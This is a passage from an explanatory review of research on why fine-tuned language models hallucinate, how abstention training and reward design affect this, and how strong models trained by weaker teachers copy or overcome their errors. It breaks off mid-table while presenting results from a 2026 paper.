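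As a remedy, Schulman proposed including admissions of doubt, challenges to false premises and corrections of errors in the demonstrations, so that the model learns how to do these things. Reinforcement learning would then teach it when to do them.

### What a model does with unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They used TriviaQA, a set of questions with short factual answers, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects with options A to D.

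First they measured how unfamiliar each question was to the base model, by showing it a few solved examples followed by the question. For TriviaQA, they drew 12 answers and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For MMLU, they took the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right letter, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the result was above 0.36, which corresponds to a probability below about 70%. The "unfamiliar" MMLU questions could therefore include some on which the model already favoured the right answer.

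Their hypothesis starts from the loss. On an unfamiliar question, the model has little to connect the question with its answer. It can still lower its loss by learning what sort of reply usually goes with questions of this kind. Kang and colleagues call the best such pattern of replies a "blind guess", and define it as the one with the lowest total loss on all the unfamiliar training examples:

$$G = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x,s)\in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s)$$

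G is the blind guess, P is any candidate distribution over replies, U is the set of unfamiliar training examples, x is a question, s is the answer or reward paired with it, and 𝓛 is the loss. G does not depend on x, so it is the same distribution over replies for every unfamiliar question. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is lowest when P matches how often each reply occurs among the unfamiliar examples. The researchers predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this distribution whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

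A test on MMLU used two training sets. The answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters in the first set and split equally between B and C in the second. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

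For TriviaQA, the researchers labelled the training questions in three ways:

- Every question had its true answer.
- Familiar questions had their true answers, and unfamiliar ones had "I don't know".
- The same number of questions had "I don't know", but the researchers picked them at random.

The first model answered familiar questions mostly correctly but made more errors as questions became less familiar, even though its fine-tuning data contained no wrong answers. The second model also answered familiar questions mostly correctly, but increasingly answered "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones. The third answered "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

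The third result follows from the same arithmetic as the hundred contractors. Suppose 40% of the questions, picked at random, are labelled "I don't know". Nothing about a question predicts whether it has this label, so the model minimizes its loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 0.4 every time. It then declines 40% of the questions it could have answered and answers 60% of those it couldn't. If only unfamiliar questions have the label, the model can lower its loss by using any internal sign that it lacks the answer. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, suggest that such signs exist.

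So Schulman was too pessimistic about demonstrations in one respect. They can teach a model when to admit ignorance, as well as how, provided that the examples admit ignorance about things the model itself doesn't know. Adding admissions of ignorance without regard to what the model knows makes it less useful and no more honest.

A contractor's hedges have a related defect. The contractor writes "I'm not sure" based on their own knowledge, not the model's. These hedges are still better than random, since some facts are obscure to people and models alike.

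### The same experiment with rewards

Kang and colleagues then replaced the example answers with rewards. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version and scored 0 in the other. With probability p of being right, a model that answers can expect

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

which is never below −3. Under the first version, it therefore never pays to abstain. Under the second, answering pays only when p is above 0.6, and a blind guess among four letters loses 1.75 points on average. The models behaved accordingly. As questions became less familiar, the first reward produced more random guesses and the second more abstentions.

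A model that never produces "I don't know" can never earn a reward for it, a difficulty with this approach that Goldberg had foreseen. The researchers avoided this by starting from models they had already fine-tuned to abstain on half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA questions.

Checking every statement in a long answer is too slow for reinforcement learning, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict the score. The reward model also has gaps in its knowledge, and it fills them in the same way. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model tended to rate unfamiliar answers as true if every unfamiliar answer in its training data was true, and as false if every one was false.

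The source of a reward model's training texts can affect how it scores claims it cannot verify. The researchers trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model, and another on texts written by Llama 2 7B, the model on which the reward model was built. An automatic fact-checker supplied the scores for both. GPT-3.5 was often right about things the first reward model could not verify, so that reward model learned to give such claims high scores. Llama's texts tended to be wrong about exactly the facts the second reward model lacked, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

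After supervised fine-tuning alone, 47% of the facts in Llama's biographies were true. Reinforcement learning with the trusting reward model raised this to 53%, and with the suspicious one to 64%. For plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. When asked about "Sam and Friends", the model with only supervised fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The one trained with the suspicious reward model wrote a single vague, slightly inaccurate sentence about short films with puppets.

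These experiments cover one fairly small model and a few narrow tasks. Kang and colleagues also say that their account works best for questions that are entirely unfamiliar, and that many real questions are partly familiar.

### When the model does learn the new facts

A model guesses blindly when it has not yet learned the unfamiliar answers. With enough repetition it learns them, as Goldberg's readers supposed. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how this harms the model.

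The researchers worked with Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about people, places and works, such as where somebody was born. To test which answers the base model could already produce, they prompted it with each question alongside ten sets of solved examples. Each time they took its most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories. The most probable answer was always right on HighlyKnown questions and sometimes right on MaybeKnown ones. On WeaklyKnown questions only random samples were ever right, and on Unknown questions no answer was.

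The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with true answers, varying the share of Unknown ones. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the rest. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them made almost no difference. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned them. A simple formula describes the pattern well:

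$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned, and |D| is the size of the training set. If half of the set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

Prolonged fine-tuning on Unknown questions alone made the model worse at questions it could already answer, even though every training answer was correct. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

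Two remedies are to stop training early and to filter out the Unknown questions. But keeping only the questions the model answers most reliably is a mistake. Training on HighlyKnown questions gave 40.5% accuracy overall, against 43.6% for MaybeKnown ones, because the MaybeKnown set improved the model's accuracy on questions it had answered correctly only some of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues tried a third remedy, replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. This measure slightly overstates the method's benefit, because a model can raise it by declining hard questions. The table restates their results as shares of all test questions, for a training set that was half known and half Unknown.

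| Label on Unknown questions | Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, the relabelling removed well over half of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of right answers by about seven points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The method also made long training much safer, since the share of wrong answers no longer grew.

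### Habit or interference

Gekhman and colleagues leaned towards Schulman's explanation of why learning one fact can make a model lose another. Training on questions such as where a place is located also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that never appeared in training, such as who founded a company. This looked to them like a general habit of giving answers without a basis.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation against two others: that the network runs out of capacity, and that new facts interfere with similar facts it already holds. They first reproduced the loss of accuracy in newer models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on facts it had known well but did not see in fine-tuning peaked at 93%, then fell about 15 points as it learned 8,000 new facts. Without the new facts, accuracy stayed level.

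They then taught the model that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes as names. The model learned every new fact in both conditions. With a million places that had realistic names, its accuracy on real facts dropped by 39 points. With codes, the drop never exceeded four points at any scale. Mixing code fragments into the names produced intermediate drops. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures, and 10.3 for pure names.

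If the model had simply run out of capacity, it should have done worse in both conditions. The researchers argue that a habit of answering should also have done equal damage in both, since both reward answers about places the model has never encountered. This second inference is weaker, because a model could learn to guess about things with code-like names without changing how it answers about ordinary places. Such a habit might spread further the more a code looks like a name. But other evidence also favours interference. The model's internal representations of real places shifted while it learned the name-like places, but hardly shifted while it learned the codes, once it had learned the question format.

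The explanation also led to a fix. The researchers saved a copy of the model after one pass through familiar questions, then penalized the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. The loss of old facts fell from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned the new ones almost as well as before. They also tried updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text. This protected the old facts (93.1% accuracy, against 78.0% with ordinary fine-tuning), but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

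All of this concerns questions the model used to answer correctly, not questions it could never answer. Under either fix, every example in the question-answering experiment still pairs a question with an answer, so neither fix gives the model a reason to write "I don't know". Kaplan and colleagues have therefore weakened one piece of evidence for Schulman's argument, but Kang and colleagues' results, which directly concern invented answers, still stand.

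The tendency to invent answers also appears before fine-tuning. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individual people, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data. They were less confident about these people than about the ones they had been trained on, so confidence could still help distinguish the two groups. No contractor had taught these models to answer, although every biography in their training text stated a birthplace and an employer. Fine-tuning on new people then quickly damaged what the models knew about the old ones, which fits the interference account. Mixing old biographies back in only partly helped.

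### Teaching models to abstain

Researchers now call the relabelling method abstention fine-tuning. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), like several other papers, defines the task by the model's earlier performance. It counts a question as known if the model answered it correctly before fine-tuning, and as unknown if it did not. Because the labels depend on the model, a developer who moves to a better base model has to test the questions again. Otherwise, the old labels will teach the new model to decline questions it can answer, which is the second half of Schulman's warning.

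Results vary a good deal. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that such training can leave a model declining too many questions or still inventing too many answers. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) reports that only 56.7% of the abstentions by a model trained this way were warranted. The paper attributes this to the model learning the wording of abstention without learning where its knowledge ends. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from one model, and it is hard to reconcile with the second and third TriviaQA models, which differed in whether their abstentions tracked their knowledge. The result does show that correct labels don't guarantee success.

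Rewards offer finer control because a developer can adjust how much an abstention is worth. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Supervised training on abstentions beforehand sometimes helped the models abstain when they should.

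### The style of ChatGPT without its knowledge

Schulman's prediction about models trained on ChatGPT's answers was soon partly tested. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's output and reported that these models performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitators to measure how close such models came.

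The imitators, which had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, started as GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. They were trained on up to about 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

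However, the imitators were no more accurate than the base models on any of three tests with known answers: MMLU for general knowledge, Natural Questions (questions answerable from Wikipedia) for factual recall, and HumanEval for programming. Training on more of ChatGPT's conversations sometimes lowered their scores, but using a larger base model raised scores on all three tests.

An answer can win approval without being accurate. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator were asked how one family of reinforcement-learning methods improves on an older one. Both replied with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT was mostly right, but the researchers judged the imitator's content completely inaccurate. A rater who doesn't know the subject would find the two answers equally competent.

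The 70% figure includes ties and excludes programming questions, which the researchers left out because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. The imitators had improved at following instructions, which the base models often failed to do. But the raters mostly could not see where the imitators had failed to improve.

A second experiment limits this conclusion. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. A model trained on these improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. They take this to mean that imitation works for a narrow task. Gekhman and colleagues' findings suggest it worked because the examples, though too few to contain most of the facts in the test, can teach a model to produce facts it has already learned. Broad imitation gave the models little practice at this and mostly trained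 them to sound like ChatGPT.

### Hedges in the training data

If models copy the style of their examples, the amount of doubt in those examples matters. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction data sets (Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat). Expressions of certainty outnumbered hedges in every set except Tülu 3.

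The count is crude. Its list of certainty words includes "will", "should" and "evidence", so a cooking instruction that uses "should" counts as a confident claim. The list also includes "likely" and "I believe", which many people would call hedges. In three of the four data sets, the largest group was words the researchers classed as neutral or ambiguous. The figures also don't show whether the hedges appeared where a model would need them.

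Counting certainty words may miss the most important case, plain answers such as "The capital is Tarawa", which contain no marker of confidence or doubt. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) notes that people rely on plain statements like this even more than on emphatic ones. A demonstrator who writes down only an answer therefore already sounds confident enough for readers to rely on it.

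Later training can further discourage models from expressing uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues summarise two studies of reward models trained on human preferences. In the first, by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, the reward models predicted higher rewards for plain statements than for emphatic ones, and negative rewards for hedged ones. The second, by Leng and colleagues, found a preference for high certainty both in a reward model and in a language model trained directly on people's preferences. A model that had learned to hedge from its demonstrations could therefore lose the habit during preference training. But Ulmer and colleagues also cite work by Tian and colleagues in which the percentages that models gave for their own confidence became better calibrated after training on human feedback.

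Getting a model to hedge is easy, but its hedges may carry little information. Rathi and colleagues gave models ten solved examples before each question, five worded with certainty and five with doubt, in random order. The models produced both kinds of wording. Among the answers each model gave in the strongest terms, 15% were wrong for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither Llama model was noticeably more accurate when it sounded certain than when it sounded doubtful. Like the third TriviaQA model, these models had seen examples of doubt that were unrelated to what they knew, but here the examples were in the prompt and the models were not fine-tuned.

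Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges consistently but in their own way, so that "perhaps" might regularly mean high confidence. For 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they measured internal confidence by asking each question repeatedly and checking whether the answers contradicted one another. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge. The averages differed little between hedges and shifted from one set of questions to another. The models did rank the expressions fairly consistently, but for most of them much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. In Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the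 researchers left out unhedged sentences.

### If the demonstrators are wrong

Kang et al. and Gekhman et al. gave their models correct answers to questions the models could not answer. In the earlier example, the contractors' answers were mostly wrong, and the model could not do better. How should this difference affect what the model learns?

The accuracy of the demonstrators' answers probably has very little effect on how a model answers unfamiliar questions. A model that has no idea who founded a company can't tell the founder's name from any other plausible name. Its guess depends only on how often each kind of reply occurs in the training data, so replacing each correct name there with a wrong one of the same sort would leave the guess roughly the same. The model should still produce names without hedging. On this account, paying for more accurate contractors would do little to stop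 a model from inventing answers to new questions beyond its knowledge.

A model trained for long enough would memorise the contractors' errors. Errors that many contractors share would also change what the model guesses. If contractors who don't know a country's capital usually name its largest city, the model can learn to do the same for countries that no contractor wrote about. Independent errors would leave its guesses spread over many names. Where the model has already learned more accurate information than the contractor has, that information works against the contractor's example, and the model is no longer guessing blindly.

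None of these experiments directly tests what a model learns from people's wrong, unhedged answers. Kaplan and colleagues came closest, with a program that stated thousands of falsehoods about invented places as plain fact. The model learned them all, but the experiment measured how much the model forgot of old facts, not how confidently it guessed at new ones. Gekhman and colleagues decided against using made-up facts because they suspected that false facts might behave differently from true ones. ChatGPT's conversations must have contained errors too, but Gudibande and colleagues did not separate the effect of those errors from that of the correct answers.

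A direct test would train models on three versions of one data set: the contractors' answers as they wrote them, the same answers with every error corrected, and a version with "I don't know" wherever the base model fails. If Kang and colleagues are right, models trained on the first two should invent confident answers to unfamiliar questions at about the same rate, and only the third version should lower that rate.

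## A strong model taught by a weaker one

In those experiments, most of the training answers were right and the model lacked the knowledge behind them. When the demonstrator is wrong and the model knows better, the model in practice discards only part of its extra knowledge, though Gao expected an imitator to discard all of it. How much it discards depends largely on how easy the demonstrator's errors are to predict.

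### Mistakes in the prompt

A model can copy errors in its prompt without any further training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Codex, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub. Codex wrote working code less often when its prompt contained subtle bugs than when the prompt was clean. Larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that the gap between clean and buggy prompts grew with size. In the models' training data, more bugs probably follow buggy code, so a model that is good at recognising bugs can predict the next lines better by adding another. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment rather than incompetence, because the model was capable of writing the better code.

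Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside models for signs of that capability. They gave GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, up to 40 solved examples of a classification task and then a new case. Average accuracy over 14 tasks was 65.5% with true labels in the examples, but fell to 37.4% when the labels were swapped consistently, for instance by marking every positive review as negative. The model was copying the false labels and not merely confused, since in tasks with more than two labels, 40 false examples doubled how often it chose the swapped label.

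A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers applied the model's final output step to its internal state after each layer to see what it would have answered had it stopped there. Accuracy with true and false examples was similar up to about layer 13 and diverged after that. Removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with false examples to 47.7% and barely changed it with true ones (64.0%). This recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to false examples, and in two other models in the same comparison the gain was less than three points. Much of the copying came from a few attention heads, components that draw on earlier text. Removing five of them shrank the accuracy gap between true and false examples by 38.9% on average.

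Accuracy also fell when the examples contained no consistent rule to follow, by 15 points with random labels and by 12 when half the labels were right. Instruction-following doesn't explain those drops, though it could explain the one with swapped labels, since a user who swaps every label may want swapped labels.

Copying within a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model can write buggy code for one user and clean code for the next. Copying through training changes the weights and affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. It is also harder to cause, because a few thousand new examples compete with everything the model learned before. Still, *Model See, Model Do* (2026) found that code models tended to reproduce bugs from their training data rather than the fixes, even though the data contained fewer bugs than fixes overall. The versions of StarCoder2 with 3, 7 and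 15 billion parameters behaved similarly.

### A small model in place of a person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the main experiments on copying through training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they studied what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Such models didn't yet exist for most tasks, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

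1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers to half of the training questions. This is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher answer the other half. Some of its answers are wrong.
3. Fine-tune a large model on the teacher's answers. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers to the same questions. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect teaching.

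They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of 0, and one that did as well as a student trained on correct labels would have a PGR of 1. In one of the smaller experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student, a stronger vision network, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points over its teacher, a PGR of about 42%.

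The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. The models did three types of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as science, ethics and the mood of a text. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, using the data behind ChatGPT.

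| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | An added confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; above 40% for some small gaps | Teaching in several steps, through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the chatbot answers, without the preferences |

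Students outperformed their teachers on almost every task, which we would not expect if they were simply imitating them. The results were weakest in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Extra training there raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by roughly 10 to 20 points. PGR reached only 30–40% even when this was combined with stopping training at the best point, which requires knowing the correct answers.

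In chess, larger students recovered less of the performance gap than smaller ones with the same teacher. Some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. As Gao expected, these students had lost some of their own ability even though they outperformed their teachers.

### How many of the teacher's mistakes the student repeats

Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and teacher give the same answer. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a student agreed with its teacher only when the teacher was right, agreement could not exceed the teacher's accuracy, so in those cases the students must have repeated some of the teacher's mistakes.

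With two possible answers, one can work out how many. If A is the agreement, and s and w are the accuracies of the student and the teacher, the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeats is

$$e = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A - s}{2(1 - w)}$$

In an invented case, the teacher answers 70% of the questions correctly, the student answers 75% correctly, and they agree on 85%. The student then repeats two thirds of the teacher's mistakes. If the student's errors were unrelated to the teacher's, it would repeat only a quarter. Some of the extra overlap would occur without copying, because some questions are hard for both models.

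The formula also shows that a student repeats more than half of its teacher's mistakes whenever it agrees with the teacher more often than it is correct. Burns and colleagues mention a few settings in which agreement fell below the student's accuracy, all with the added confidence loss. This suggests that students on the yes-or-no tasks usually repeated more than half of their teacher's mistakes, even while outperforming it.

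Larger students repeated fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they have more capacity to memorise them. One might expect the opposite from Codex, where bugs in the prompt did relatively more damage to larger models. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for large models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

Longer training made the copying worse when the gap between teacher and student was wide. The student's accuracy rose and then fell, often well before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct answers, which would not be available in a real application. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on held-out questions gained only about five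 of the 15 points. The researchers expect that with unlimited data the student would imitate its teacher perfectly and the PGR would fall to zero, in line with the mathematics of behaviour cloning.

The student keeps what it knows even when it copies the teacher's mistakes. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers used correct answers to train a simple classifier to read the solution from the large model's last internal state. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the model had any fine-tuning, and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on the teacher's flawed labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. The weak labels made the right answer easier to find inside the student, even though the student's own output was noticeably less accurate than the classifier. As with GPT-J, the network contained better information than its answers showed.

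*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) attributes the students' partial success to a network's tendency to learn the simplest rule that fits its data. If the large model already has a clear concept of a positive review, "answer by whether the review is positive" may be a simpler rule for it to learn than the teacher's muddled version. The improvement in reward modelling fits this account, since the extra training on chatbot answers strengthened the relevant concepts without revealing which answer people preferred.

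Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove something similar for two-layer networks, where a weak teacher's labels are enough to draw out the knowledge the student needs from its earlier training. The student also keeps its unrelated knowledge, whereas standard fine-tuning makes it forget some of it when the features overlap. Large language models are much more complicated than the networks in the proof.

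### A loss that lets the student disagree

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

For a yes-or-no question x, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" and f_w(x) is the teacher's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE is the cross-entropy, the same sort of penalty as in ordinary fine-tuning, which is smallest when the student's probability matches the target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

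The formula is equivalent to training the student on a blend of the two answers. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the student gives it a probability of 0.8 while the teacher gives it only 0.3. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in the right answer.

The same calculation can also reinforce the student's mistakes. If the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the target is 0.175, so the student moves further from the truth. Once α reaches 0.75, the teacher can't move the target for any question to the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's prediction. The teacher influences the student mainly early in training and through what the student learns on other questions.

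A student that reinforces its own answers could also drift into saying "yes" to everything. The researchers prevented this by setting the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch counted as "yes". This requires knowing roughly how often "yes" is correct, and it becomes impractical when there are many possible answers.

For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the teacher fell mainly on questions that the teacher had got wrong, and the student lost less accuracy late in training. But the loss sometimes did harm when the student was only a little stronger than the teacher, or on tasks where larger models do worse even with correct labels. In those cases, there was less reason to favor the student's answers over the teacher's. The gains are also only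 in accuracy, and a loss that pushes every answer towards 0 or 1 could well leave the remaining errors more confident than before.

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to teach Llama 3 8B. The student beat its teacher on all 21 sets of questions that could show a difference. The confidence loss did better than the plain loss on 16 of them, which the group considered only weak evidence of a benefit. It estimated that Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at these model sizes.

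EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds produced no consistent improvement. The group warned that after many rounds the student might settle on whichever rule it learns most easily, even one unrelated to the task. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion, that a model can improve without outside labels if what it learned in pre-training already approximates the truth well.

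### Whether human errors are easier to copy

A large model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and is good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Its training does much less to teach it what mistakes a small language model makes. A student might therefore copy human mistakes far more easily than a small model's, in which case Burns and colleagues' results are too optimistic.

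They raised this objection and agreed that it may inflate their results, so they tested what happens when errors are easy to copy. In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's verdict and asked for the student's. The student could then imitate the teacher just by repeating a word from the prompt. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but it did not protect the student on most of them.

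Another test kept the number of errors fixed and changed their pattern. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the student could not predict the errors, and on one set of science questions it became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the student learned the pattern much faster than it learned a small model's natural errors. In a third version, the teacher used only information also available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's reasoning exactly, and it hardly improved on the teacher.

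This is again the difference between independent and shared errors, which also determines how well a majority vote among many weak demonstrators works. Human errors surely fall between random noise and a verdict printed in the question, but these tests can't show where. Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct check, in which people with a third-grade education would supervise the strongest models.

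The researchers also worried that the students' pre-training text already included examples of people doing these tasks well. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern. The vision network had not been trained on any classification labels before AlexNet's, yet it still recovered 42% of the gap.

### Human labels against the model's own

If a model knows better than its demonstrators, perhaps it could do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models label their own training data. Their method looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that contain no contradictions:

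$$U(D) = \lambda \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

D is the whole set of questions x and labels y. The sum measures the probability the model assigns to each label given all the others, I(D) counts contradictions, and λ sets the balance between the two. A contradiction occurs, for example, when two different answers to the same math problem are both labeled correct, or when two replies are each labeled better than the other.

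The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight. At each step, the algorithm picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises and may keep it if U falls, though less often as the search goes on. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

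The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The table gives accuracy on new questions.

| Task | Correct labels (%) | Crowdsourced human labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | Model's own labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

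On the third task, the model did slightly better with its own labels than with human labels, each of which came from one person comparing a pair of replies. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority judgment of four people, so the model's answers matched the majority slightly more often when it didn't use the individual raters' labels.

The difference was larger on a task that people do poorly. The model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators labelled 48 examples for a prompt, and only 53.8% of their labels were right. On the test questions, people were right about 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time when its prompt contained its own labels, the same as with correct labels. It did much worse with the human labels.

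To test whether the models were simply insensitive to wrong labels, Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were as accurate as the model's own but had errors in random places. In prompts, these always worked substantially less well than the model's own labels. This is compatible with Burns and colleagues' finding that random errors do little harm, because that study compared random errors with a weaker model's errors, while Wen and colleagues compared them with the model's own. A model's own mistakes probably do it little harm because it would have made them anyway, and for the same reason training on them can't correct the model.

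The method fails when the model has no way to guess what people want. The researchers invented a preference for poems that contain the word "sun" and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance. It would have needed demonstrations from a person who had that preference.

The researchers also tried the method on a commercial-scale chatbot. They trained one reward model on labels produced by the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet and another on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production, then used each to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A third reward model scored the two assistants equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better for maths and code, which would mean that the model could still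 learn from competent people in those areas.

### Newer results, and a problem with the measure

By 2026, some students were coming close to the ceiling. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) achieved this by filtering the teacher's answers. They trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal state, whether each answer was right, then fine-tuned the student only on the answers the network rated most likely to be right. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of general-knowledge and reasoning questions for the largest student in each of two model families.

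| | OLMo2-13B (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1 | 52.6 |
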